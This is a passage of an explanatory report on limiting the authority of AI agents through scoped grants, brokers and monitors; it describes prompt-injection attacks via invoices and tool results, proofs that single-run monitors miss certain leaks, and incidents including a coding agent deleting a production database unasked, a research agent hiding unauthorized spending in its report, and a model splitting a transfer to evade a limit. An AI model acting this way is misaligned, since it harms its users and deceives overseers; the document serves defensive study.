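A grant caps the total loss only if it sets both a maximum amount per payment and a use count. Without a use count, an assistant making one payment a second could empty the account in just over a minute. Niyikiza's core format has no use count, so a grant in that format allows this loss unless other software counts the payments.

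The account rule doesn't change the maximum, but it may be the most valuable limit. Acme, unlike a criminal, would probably refund a mistaken payment. Someone who hijacks the assistant to steal money gets nothing under the full grant.

These figures cover only the agent's payments. The false notice about Acme's bank details could lead the accountant to send a much larger sum to a criminal next month. No limit in the grant applies to that payment, because the accountant makes it. Permitted calls can also combine to cause harm that none of them would cause alone.

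The possible damage also adds up across tasks. If the manager issues 60 such grants in 90 days, an assistant that misuses every one can misdirect 72,000 euros, nearly as much as with the standing key. But it would have to misuse all 60 without anyone noticing, and it could send the money only to the 60 named suppliers.

### The chance of an attack and the size of the loss

The expected loss from an attack is at most the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the blast radius. With the standing key, a 5.5% chance of success gives a bound of 4,400 euros. A better model that lowers the chance to 2% reduces the bound to 1,600 euros, and replacing the key with the task grant then reduces it to 24 euros.

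Grants mainly reduce the damage a successful attack can do. They may also slightly reduce the chance of one, since an assistant that can open only one file reads less text that could contain an attack. Better models mainly reduce the chance, so the two measures complement each other. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 87%. For an agent that many people can send text to, it is therefore safer to plan around the damage an attack could do than around its chance of success.

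### Confining a hijacked sub-agent

*Delegation Without Trust* assumes that an attacker already controls everything the model writes. Dantuluri and Sundi, of the security company VotalAI, tested whether such an attacker could exceed the agent's authority.

One broker, a program of about 160 lines, issues tokens and checks every tool call. When one agent passes work to another, the broker signs a new short-lived token with less authority and ties it to the receiving program's identity. It also logs the delegation chain and can revoke a token along with all tokens derived from it.

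For comparison, the researchers built a system in which the first agent gets one broad token and passes it unchanged to sub-agents and tools. Only the model's judgment restricts what it does. This baseline is realistic, since the researchers found no stricter defaults in three popular agent frameworks. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. The authorization specification for MCP did somewhat better, mainly because each token works with only one server.

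They tried four attacks on both systems:

- steering an agent into misusing its authority;
- replaying a stolen token;
- getting an agent to use permissions beyond its task;
- taking over a sub-agent.

All four attacks succeeded against the comparison system and failed against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction from a token or using the child of a revoked token. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens, but random guesses have practically no chance against a keyed hash, so this test is better evidence that the program correctly rejects malformed input.

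"Blocked" here means only that the broker stops a hijacked agent from going beyond its token. The agent can still misuse anything the token permits.

The researchers then measured blast radius by counting the actions available to a hijacked sub-agent. Across 2,000 random scenarios, the sub-agent could use all 8,100 combinations of tool and resource with the broad token, and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The size of this gap depends on how large they made the simulated environment. They put more weight on the finding that a sub-agent's reach under the broker doesn't grow as the company adds tools and files. Counting actions doesn't measure harm, because one permitted action could be reading a calendar or deleting a database.

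Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model's response time. The effect on legitimate work is unknown, because the researchers used no live model and didn't measure how often the broker refused a call that a task needed. They assumed that each sub-agent receives the right authority, that the broker works correctly, and that attackers can't impersonate another program. When they gave the attacker the victim's identity credentials, a stolen token worked. VotalAI, which sells a related product, hasn't released the broker's code, so outsiders can't rerun the tests.

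### Leaks through permitted destinations

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that controls where agents send data. The tests used live models and measured whether legitimate tasks still worked. Each grant specifies its holder and purpose, the kinds of data the holder may handle, and the permitted operations and destinations. It also limits further delegation. Cancelling a grant cancels everything derived from it, but grants in the tested version have no expiry time.

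The researchers used five office workflows, including summarizing a confidential contract and reviewing code. They placed hostile instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. The instructions told the agent to send data outside, create a helper with extra authority or continue after the user had cancelled the task. The researchers paired each of the 45 resulting attacks with a harmless version of the same task.

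Two small open models were tested on 45 attacks. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of them and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. It did not make the models less susceptible to the attacks, and in one longer test Qwen tried the same forbidden transmission again after a refusal. Current models would propose the attacker's action far less often, but that doesn't affect the blocking, because the check doesn't depend on the model.

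In a larger test with scripted agents, the researchers compared DelegateGuard with four alternatives over 450 runs:

| Defense | Attacked tasks that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on which data may go where | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any message that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

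A fixed list of destinations prevented as many leaks as DelegateGuard did. The two differed in ten cases that the researchers designed to separate them. In five, an agent continued after the user cancelled the task, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. The fixed list allowed all ten, and DelegateGuard blocked them. A very simple limit therefore provided most of the protection against leaks, and the more elaborate grants helped when a user cancelled a task or a tool handled several kinds of data.

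The remaining 20% all came from the code review workflow, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. A hijacked agent can put a secret vulnerability in that comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can prevent such a leak if it decides using only the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and delegation chain. A harmless comment and one that contains the secret can match on all of these, so a monitor that allows the first must also allow the second.

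The proof would not apply to a grant that specified the exact text of the comment, but the agent would then have nothing to write. Limits on reading are more practical, because the assistant can only leak what it has seen. If the manager asked it to email the receipt to Acme, the free-text body could carry secrets, but the grant allows the assistant to read only one invoice, which Acme wrote.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

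On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent was reportedly Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

Abdelwahab describes what happened in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post from Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete` on the production storage volume. Nobody had told it to delete anything. It had apparently decided that deletion would help fix an unrelated problem.

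heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the whole incident took nine seconds and that the latest backup available to PocketOS was three months old. Its founder, Crane, said that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could delete production data. Railway later recovered the database.

A token that allowed only domain changes, or one that expired when the domain work ended, would have prevented the deletion. A limit on the number of uses wouldn't have helped, because the deletion took only one call. Proof of possession wouldn't have helped either if the private key was on the same machine as the token.

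Abdelwahab's claim that Railway already offered a suitable scope is doubtful. Apart from OAuth permissions for third-party apps, Railway's tokens can be limited to an account, a workspace, or a project and its environments, but not to particular operations. A token for the staging environment alone would have stopped the agent. But the domains presumably belonged to the production system, and the agent could still have deleted the database with a production token.

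Railway's main repair was to delay deletions through its programming interface, not to narrow the token. The interface had deleted volumes immediately, while the dashboard already waited 48 hours. Railway (2026) announced a week after the incident that both now wait. A delay like this also protects against an agent whose grant correctly includes deletion, which no limit on tools can do.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

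In August 2025, attackers used the authority of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, without having to mislead a model. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers and connected it to their records in Salesforce, a customer database. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' systems.

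*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the attackers exported large amounts of Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August and searched it for passwords and access keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers also had tokens for other services connected to Drift, including Slack and Microsoft Azure.

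One victim, Cloudflare (2025), reported that the attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August, they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the tokens the attackers had used on 20 August, three days after the theft. The stolen text included 104 Cloudflare access tokens, so the possible harm extended beyond Salesforce. Cloudflare replaced those tokens and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

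A short expiry alone would have done little, since a ten-minute token outlasts a three-minute export. The attackers had also stolen refresh tokens, which let an app get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Proof of possession would have helped only if the private keys were somewhere the attackers couldn't copy them, such as in dedicated hardware. Even then, the attackers might have been able to use the keys from inside Drift's systems.

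Limits on tools and arguments would probably have reduced the loss most. A chat agent that records sales leads needs to create a record and perhaps look up one customer, but has no obvious need to export every support case. If each conversation had also had its own grant, the attackers would have gotten only the grants in use when they broke in, instead of permanent access to hundreds of companies.

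The same theft provides some evidence that narrower access limits damage. The attackers used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues note that the attackers could reach only accounts that had been specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company.

### When containment fails

A grant can't contain an agent that has another route to the tool. If PocketOS had given its agent a perfect ten-minute grant for the staging environment, the agent could still have found the broad token on the disk and called Railway directly. Operators therefore have to remove old keys from any machine an agent can search. Tran-Truong and colleagues add that tool calls, messages, memory writes and new delegations must all pass through the monitor, and that network rules must stop agents from opening their own connections. Operators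 also need records that the agent doesn't write. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that left its unauthorized spending out of its report.

Containment also depends on whoever decides what the grant permits. Tran-Truong and colleagues kept DelegateGuard unchanged and introduced mistakes into its grants. Adding one outside destination for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks through. The other 15 failed only because they relied on cancelled grants. Some mistakes, such as allowing an unused operation or extra delegation, were harmless by themselves. Others, such as leaving out permission to transmit data, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. A company would soon notice that its agents had stopped working, but it might not notice an extra destination until someone used it.

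Employees can make the same mistake on a consent screen. Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) says that attackers probably stole OAuth tokens belonging to users of its AI office software. At least one employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All". According to Vercel (2026), the attackers took over that employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and read settings that customers had stored there, which can include passwords and access keys. The token would have passed a signature check, because the employee had approved that much access.

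Finally, tools have to do what the issuer thinks they do. An issuer who knew Railway's dashboard could have permitted `volumeDelete` believing that anyone could undo a deletion within 48 hours. Through the API, however, deletion took effect immediately and also made the backups appear unavailable. The enforcement point would still have allowed the call, because the tool's name and the volume's identifier both matched the grant.

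## What a valid grant proves and why it does not prove intent

When the payment helper asks the bank to pay Acme 1,200 euros, the bank's enforcement point has little to go on. In Niyikiza's design, it receives the chain of grants, the tool's name, the arguments and a fresh signature, and it already has the issuer's public key. Nothing in these inputs explains why the helper is making the call. If every check passes, this is what the bank knows and doesn't know:

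| Check | What the bank knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the first grant | the issuer's key signed it | whether the issuer understood the request |
| Later signatures, parent hashes and narrowing | each holder's key passed on equal or less authority | whether the holder narrowed it sensibly |
| Times and depth | the chain is current and within the issuer's limit on hops | whether the manager still wants the job done |
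| Tool and arguments | the call fits the last grant | whether these are the right values among those allowed |
| Signature on the call | the helper's key signed this exact call very recently | what led the helper to make it |

The last signature shows only that someone used the helper's key, and that could be a thief.

### What remains unproved

For the payment to be what the manager intended, three more things have to be true:

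- The grant matches the manager's request.
- The request led to the call, and not injected text or a mistake by the model.
- The manager would endorse the effect.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. A grant might wrongly include a tool that the assistant never uses. The assistant might make a payment to Acme that the manager wanted, but only because it obeyed a hidden line in the invoice. Or the grant and the assistant's reasoning might both be correct, but a colleague has already paid Acme.

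Niyikiza acknowledges much of this in a list of threats that the design does not mitigate, including an issuer that signs overly broad grants, a dishonest enforcement point and a stolen key. The most important entry for intent is that the design doesn't control which permitted calls an agent makes, or in what order. Unintended use of this kind "is not detectable at the enforcement point". Niyikiza recommends rate limits, audit logs and behavioral monitoring to compensate, but a rate limit can't stop a single wrong payment, and a log only helps someone find it afterwards.

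Surapani and colleagues call this the intent gap. They distinguish two things that a person might be unable to deny later. The first is that the holder of a key authorized something, which a signature can prove fairly easily. The second is that a human understood and intended a particular effect. Proving this is an open problem, because a model's reasoning connects the approved task to the final call and leaves no cryptographic record. They conclude that more cryptography can't close the gap, and suggest either involving a person in important actions or proving formally that the action falls within the original instruction. Such a proof would first require someone to turn the instruction into a formal statement, which could introduce the same errors as turning it into a grant.

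Many organizations can't even establish whose task a call belongs to. Surapani and colleagues cite the Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 survey, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

### The same call for two reasons

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay Acme's March invoice if the whole order has arrived. The issuer signs a grant that lets the assistant read the invoice and the delivery record and pay Acme up to 1,200 euros. Niyikiza's constraints can't express a condition about deliveries, so the assistant has to check whether the whole order has arrived.

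In one case, everything has arrived, and the assistant pays as the manager asked. In the other, half the order is missing, but the invoice contains a hidden instruction to ignore the delivery record and pay at once, and the assistant follows it.

| | Order complete | Half the order missing | Does the bank receive this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Acme invoice grant | the same grant | yes |
| Call | pay Acme 1,200 euros | the same call | yes |
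| Signature | valid | valid | yes |
| Delivery record | complete | incomplete | no |
| Reason for the call | the manager's request | the hidden line | no |

The bank can base its decision only on what it receives. If its inputs are the same in both cases, its decision rule gives the same result, so it must either allow both payments or refuse both. The time and random identifier in the signed record may differ, but the program generates them in the same way whatever the reason for the call. Replacing the bank's rules with a more capable model wouldn't help, because the inputs don't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

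The same problem arises with permissions that look harmless. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent with permission to read email could use that permission to summarize meeting notes or to find password reset links.

Surapani and colleagues show how the outcome depends on where the enforcement point is. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. A gateway at the email service detects a valid token and an outside recipient. Without more information, it must either refuse all outside email or allow this message. A check built into the email tool doesn't receive the invitation, so it also can't distinguish this message from one the user requested.

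A guard inside the agent's runtime can make the distinction if it has a record of where each piece of content came from. But a sub-agent might call the email tool by a route that avoids this guard, so Surapani and colleagues want a second check at the service, which can refuse such calls.

### Evidence that would separate the cases

The most obvious extra evidence of intent is the user's message. If the manager had asked only for a summary of the invoice, but the grant wrongly included the payment tool, the message would show that nobody had asked for a payment. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) treats the user's request as the only trusted statement of intent.

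The user's message has to reach the enforcement point without passing through the agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, a system that takes authority only from text the user submitted, not from the rest of the conversation. A model often repeats names and addresses from injected text, and if those repetitions counted as evidence, injected text could be used to authorize the action it calls for. Argus uses a model to list the files, hosts and addresses in the user's text, then discards any that the exact words don't support. It applies the same test to any permission beyond reading.

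In the delivery example, though, the manager's message is the same in both cases. Checking where each argument came from doesn't help either, because Acme's account number comes from the same supplier record both times. The assistant also reads the invoice both times, so a rule against paying after reading an untrusted document would block both payments.

Two kinds of evidence would distinguish them. One is the delivery record, if the enforcement point reads it directly instead of relying on the assistant's account. Someone would first have to turn "if the whole order has arrived" into a rule about that record. The other is a new approval that the manager gives after checking the delivery record. Niyikiza leaves signed approvals out of the basic check, so an extension would have to define what the manager signs and how recent the approval must be.

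### A purpose written by the model

*AGENTCAP* includes a field in its tokens, called the declared intent, where the agent states a purpose for each call. In its example banking policy, the permission to send money accepts two purposes, `pay_bill` and `send_payment`. Because the model supplies the purpose, the field is "not a trusted assertion of benign behavior". The assistant would presumably write `pay_bill` in both delivery cases, and a model that knew it was doing something wrong could also write a purpose the policy accepts.

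The field still has some value because it stops an agent from using a token issued for one purpose under an unrelated one. *AGENTCAP* also records every refusal and multiplies the agent's trust score by 0.7 each time. From the default of 0.8, the score falls to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses permission to make changes after the second refusal, and the system isolates it after the third. These penalties catch an agent that guesses at purposes until one works, but not one that gives an acceptable purpose the first time.

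Signing the intent field doesn't make it more truthful. In *AGENTCAP*, a policy engine separate from the agent issues and signs the tokens. Its signature shows that nobody has changed the field since it was signed, but the contents are still the model's claim. In a checklist for new deployments, Surapani and colleagues ask whether any authorization depends on the model being truthful about its own intent. They find a similar circularity when a model writes the policy that will govern it, because a manipulated prompt could then lead the model to give itself more authority.

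A purpose written by the user is better evidence, since hidden text in an invoice can't alter it. But something still has to decide whether a particular call serves that purpose.

### A grant for one exact call

An issuer could avoid most of this interpretation by permitting only one exact call. Suppose the manager reads and approves a payment of 1,200 euros to Acme's account, and the grant allows that payment once, between 9:00 and 9:10. This grant seems to match what the manager wants.

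It does come close. A hijacked assistant can't change the payee or the amount. Its reason for making the call matters much less, because the manager has approved the payment itself instead of leaving the decision to the assistant. A hidden line that says "pay Acme now" would only trigger a payment that the manager had already approved. Payment systems use this approach. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how a hash binds the mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol to the contents of a transaction, so altering those contents breaks the match.

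The assistant still controls the timing. Ten minutes makes little difference to an invoice but could matter a great deal for an order to sell shares. The assistant could also fail to pay at all, because a grant permits an action but can't make an agent perform it. If hidden text leads the assistant to skip the payment, the enforcement point has no call to check.

The facts may also change after the approval. If a colleague pays Acme in the meantime, for instance, the manager's grant remains valid. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for authority that was valid but becomes stale, for example because the user has changed the instructions. *Provable Authority* partly addresses this by checking evidence and its freshness each time someone relies on an authority, before issuing a single-use credential for the transaction. This can only catch changes that someone has arranged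 to check for, such as payment of the invoice.

The manager may also have misunderstood the approval. If a forged invoice supplied the account number, the manager could approve the exact call that pays the criminal. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "Allow this action?" prompt turns the human into a confused deputy, because the human can't see what authority they are lending. The researchers propose showing the arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. That should reduce mistakes, but the signature would still record only that the manager approved the call, not what they understood about it.

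Finally, the exact call is often unknown when the task begins. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent finds one for $847, and the grant allows up to $1,500. Nobody could have written $847 into the grant before the search, but with the higher limit, a manipulated search result could steer the agent to a $1,400 ticket. Asking the user to approve the $847 fare keeps the agent from spending more than that, but the user still can't tell whether a cheaper flight existed.

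Exact grants suit only a few of the calls in a task. If the user had to approve every call in advance, the agent would have nothing left to decide, and an ordinary script could carry out the task.

### Whether software can verify intent

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that no check can verify intent, only estimate it. An enforcement point can establish that a payment is under 1,200 euros, and anyone can confirm this afterwards, but it can't establish that the payment is what the manager wanted, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe the manager's state of mind. Asking the manager later provides some evidence, but the reply may depend on how things turned out, and a manager who doesn't complain may be tolerating a mistake.

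They therefore want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules, and a separate estimate of how well the action matches the user's intent. They object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a specification that Mastercard and Google released in 2026, because it could lead an auditor or customer to believe that someone has verified what the user wanted. They consider the specification's engineering sound, because it binds limits such as the amount, merchant and time window, and carries the user's open-ended instructions without claiming that cryptography enforces them.

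Discussions of this problem often cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Shi and colleagues apply this to agents. They imagine an agent that ignores all outside instructions, simulates an arbitrary program, and deletes the root directory if and only if that program eventually stops. A perfect test of whether this agent is safe would also determine whether the program stops, which is the halting problem and which no algorithm can solve for every program.

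The proof is about predicting everything an arbitrary agent might do, whereas the bank has to decide on one specific call. If the agent in the proof tried to delete the root directory, an enforcement point could refuse the call without knowing anything about the simulated program. Shi and colleagues reply that a harmless command to list files may lead to a later command that deletes them, and that foreseeing this would require simulating the agent's whole run. But the enforcement point can refuse a forbidden deletion when the command arrives, without having foreseen it. Harm that builds up across several permitted calls is harder to stop.

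Rice's theorem also requires a precisely defined property, and "what the manager wanted" isn't one. Bhatia and Neuman describe Shi and colleagues' argument but state that their own claim "does not rest on that result". Theirs is the stronger position, because even if every program were easy to analyze, nobody would have specified what the manager intended.

For agents that pass tasks to one another, Patil (2026) similarly argues in *SentinelAgent* that no deterministic check on ordinary language can catch every departure from the original intent without also rejecting some legitimate tasks. Patil supports this with an analogy to Rice's theorem and eight examples of ambiguous task pairs. The argument is plausible, but Patil explicitly doesn't claim a formal proof that the theorem applies.

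Patil's system enforces six properties with fixed rules, such as narrowing authority at each hop. Only its intent check is probabilistic. A small language model judges whether a subtask contradicts the original request. Without extra training, the model caught 1.7% of malicious subtasks. Training on 190 examples of government tasks raised this to 88.3%, but sophisticated paraphrasing got past the check in 20 of 23 attempts. These results show that accuracy can depend heavily on wording, but they don't show how accurately intent can be estimated, because larger models would probably do much better.

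Bhatia and Neuman are right about open-ended requests, but they overstate the lack of ground truth. PocketOS clearly did not want its production database deleted. People can often agree that an action was wrong without a formal definition of intent, and designers can use those cases to test a check. Such tests will be less informative about ambiguous requests, where people disagree about the right answer.

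Zhu and Wang's intent certificates also give a definite answer, but to a different question, which is whether a call matches a written record. Software can test that exactly, though the record is still an interpretation of the request. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* does something similar in its evaluation, where an independent judge knows which calls each request authorizes, but the office manager's bank has no such judge.

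### Acting on an estimate

Even an accurate intent check can produce mostly false warnings when hijacked calls are rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is hijacked, and the check flags 99% of hijacked calls and 1% of legitimate ones. Among 100,000 calls, it would flag 99 of the 100 hijacked ones and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones, so only about one warning in 11 would be correct. If each warning asked the user to confirm, most users would soon click "yes" out of habit.

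Bhatia and Neuman propose setting the threshold mainly by whether someone can undo the action. An assistant could save a draft on a fairly weak estimate, but would need a much stronger one to transfer money. They admit they don't know how to calibrate the threshold properly, because user feedback measures what people tolerate as well as what they intended.

An estimate is also hard to share with another company. If the assistant tells a supplier's agent that a call has a 92% chance of matching the manager's intent, the supplier can't check the figure without seeing the conversation behind it, and sharing that conversation could reveal private information. Bhatia and Neuman therefore consider a score alone worse than none if the recipient simply trusts it, because a number looks more reliable than it is.

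Refusing whenever there is doubt also has drawbacks. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an assistant pays a holding deposit on a rental apartment. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit and never gets to decide whether sharing the data would be worth it.

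One proposal is to include a remedy in each grant, such as permission to cancel a pending charge, so that the remedy remains available when another company's agent takes over. No remedy can recover a forfeited deposit, so in such cases the proposal calls for the system to explain the trade-off to the user before it stops. Developers may also weaken their intent checks if mistakes become easy to undo, although nobody has yet measured this in working systems.

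## Why approving each step does not approve the plan

An enforcement point can check every call correctly and still let an agent break the user's rules, because some rules apply to a whole run rather than a single call. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $100 on an item without approval and up to $250 a day. The agent buys three items at $90 each. Each purchase is within the item limit, but the day's total of $270 exceeds the daily limit.

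An agent may also split a payment to stay within a limit. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to follow a limit of $1,000 per transaction. The model refused to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, but with a transfer tool and the same prompt, it made two transfers of $1,000 each. The transfers comply with the limit as written, but defeat its purpose if it was meant to make someone review large payments.

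### Keeping a running total

A stored total would catch both cases. Before each purchase, the enforcement point would add the new amount to what the agent has already spent that day. The third purchase would bring the total from $180 to $270, so the enforcement point would refuse it. A use count is the simplest such total, and a spending total needs the same protection against simultaneous calls. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that *Bounded Agents*, which tracks a session's history and budgets, relies on deciding requests one at a time.

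The timing of the check matters too. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer whose losses over five years exceed $250,000. The first document lists $210,000, so the customer passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000. No step repeats the check, so the insurer issues an automatic quote, in violation of its own rule. To prevent this, the software has to recompute the total just before the insurer commits to the quote.

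### Following data from one step to the next

Limits on totals don't help when the danger is in what the agent sends. A grant might permit an agent to read a confidential file and email an approved contact, even though no one intended the contact to receive the file's contents.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this with invoices. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note trick the agent into filling a file, `report.csv`, with individual invoice rows instead of totals. The agent then asks to email that file to the auditor. The grant permits the email tool, the user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary.

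The missing evidence is where the file came from. Software outside the model can record this with labels that follow the data:

1. The agent reads the invoice rows, which have the label "raw invoice rows".
2. The agent writes `report.csv`. The software gives the new file the labels of everything the agent used to make it.
3. The agent asks to send the file. The monitor finds the label and compares it with the user's restriction.

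Labels alone can block too much, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to consider both which data the agent used and how it made the file. If the records are too incomplete to tell, the monitor built by Hossain and colleagues returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

In tests without the monitor, two small open models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. With the monitor blocking violations and unknowns, the counts fell to 6 and 7, but each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. In a separate test on 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the full monitor caught 69. It caught 48 without the links between files and only 16 without the accumulated history.

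Human reviewers need this history too. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. Those who received only a short description of the next action approved 55% of the unsafe ones. A full log in time order reduced this to 33%, and a statement of the combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", reduced it to 24%. Most of the improvement came from giving people the history at all, and the difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance.

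### Why limits on total effect are rare

Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of authorization mechanisms and found none that limits an agent's cumulative use of information according to its task. Kurady and colleagues found that most safeguards check a single prompt, conversation turn or action, while companies' own rules often concern the whole process.

It can be hard to decide which events belong to the same total. If the supplier records list Acme under two names, an enforcement point may keep two totals, each below the limit. Evidence can also be missing. A step that deletes duplicates or summarizes a document may discard facts that a later check needs. Some outside tools don't report what they did, and logs from different computers may arrive in the wrong order. When Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor with incomplete records, it caught 51 of 80 violations, down from 69.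 Blocking whenever the result was "unknown" reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%.

Storing everything also costs money and creates a new collection of sensitive data. Kurady and colleagues propose a monitor that keeps the complete history and recomputes each total from the original records, but they haven't tested it.

With information, it isn't even clear what to add up. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts may infer a relationship that none of these sources reveals alone. A limit of 50 records would be easy to enforce but wouldn't prevent this inference, since two records may be enough to reveal the relationship.

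### Local Allow, Global Deny

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines these failures collectively as compositional authorization failures, in which local checks permit every action but the result violates a global policy. The violation may appear in a single run, or only when someone compares two or more runs that each look fine.

Their global policy has five parts:

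- **Intent:** the agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- **Purpose:** what the agent discloses depends only on information that its purpose authorizes it to use.
- **Provenance:** outputs don't come from untrusted or restricted sources in forbidden ways.
- **Consent:** disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both individually and in total.
- **Delegation:** the agent uses delegated authority only after a check that it is still valid.

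A monitor with enough records can check four of these within a single run. The exception is purpose, which Pandey and colleagues illustrate with a calendar. A user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy. The assistant can read why the user is busy, but its choice of times must not depend on those reasons. Consider two possible runs:

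| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason another slot is busy | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |
| Result of each local check | allowed | allowed |

Both offers are reasonable because both slots are free. But if the assistant always behaves this way, a colleague who knows this can infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview. The message contains no confidential words, so a label that follows copied data would not detect the leak.

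### Why one run is not enough

Pandey and colleagues state the purpose rule for a set of runs *S*. For every pair of runs *t* and *u* in *S*:

if task(*t*) = task(*u*) and *D*(context(*t*)) = *D*(context(*u*)), then *α*(output(*t*)) = *α*(output(*u*))

Here *D* reduces the private context to the part the purpose authorizes, which in the example is whether each slot is free. *α* keeps the parts of the output that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and the recipient, and drops differences in wording. Runs A and B have the same task and free slots but different offers, so together they break the rule.

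Their central theorem is that a monitor that examines one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm about this rule, detects no violation of it. The proof is short:

1. Take any run *t*, and consider the set that contains only *t*.
2. The only pair to compare is *t* with itself. Its output is equal to itself, so the rule holds.
3. Every run therefore complies when considered alone, and an alarm about any single run is false.
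4. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must accept every run. It therefore accepts both A and B, and misses every other violation too.

The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor reaches its decisions, so using a more capable model as the monitor doesn't help. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. Suppose the assistant's notes in run B include "offer 11 to hint at the interview". A monitor that flagged this would be right in the ordinary sense, but the alarm counts as false under the theorem because run B satisfies the rule by itself. A single run can therefore contain useful evidence of a leak, even though it can't establish a violation of this rule.

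A designer who wants to detect such leaks has to accept some false alarms or compare runs, either during operation or in a later audit. The simplest monitor that checks one run at a time would block every offer once the assistant had read why the user was busy. That would prevent the leak but also block nearly every legitimate offer.

Comparing runs is also difficult because language models often choose at random. An assistant that flips a coin between slots 10 and 11 reveals nothing by its choice, but two of its runs may differ as A and B do. So an auditor has to check whether the reasons change how often the assistant offers each slot. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs is enough to determine this with certainty for every possible agent.

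Prevention is easier than detection here. If the assistant receives only the free and busy times, its offers can't depend on why the user is busy. A grant can ensure this by permitting a tool that returns availability but not one that reads calendar entries. The assistant then couldn't use the reasons for legitimate purposes either, such as avoiding a meeting straight after a funeral.

### Tests with judges and agents

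Pandey and colleagues tested this gap by having nine language models judge the calendar runs one action at a time. Each model judged ten scenarios three times. Eight of the models never blocked an action in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked at least one action in 3 of 30 leaking trials, but also in 1 of 30 harmless ones. All nine blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider in all 30 trials, so they weren't simply approving everything.

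When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. This supports the theorem's practical point that catching the leak required comparing the runs, not a better judge. But the published counts don't show how often the judges would flag a harmless pair of runs, which a company would need to know before using such a check.

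None of the six existing safeguards in the study compares runs. The two strongest, Fides and SAFEFLOW, label data and track where it goes, and cover seven of the study's eight kinds of failure. This classification comes from the safeguards' published designs, not from running the software.

A second experiment concerned consent, which a monitor can check in a single run. An agent using the open model Qwen3-30B worked on a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to share:

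| Guard | Runs in which the agent shared too much |
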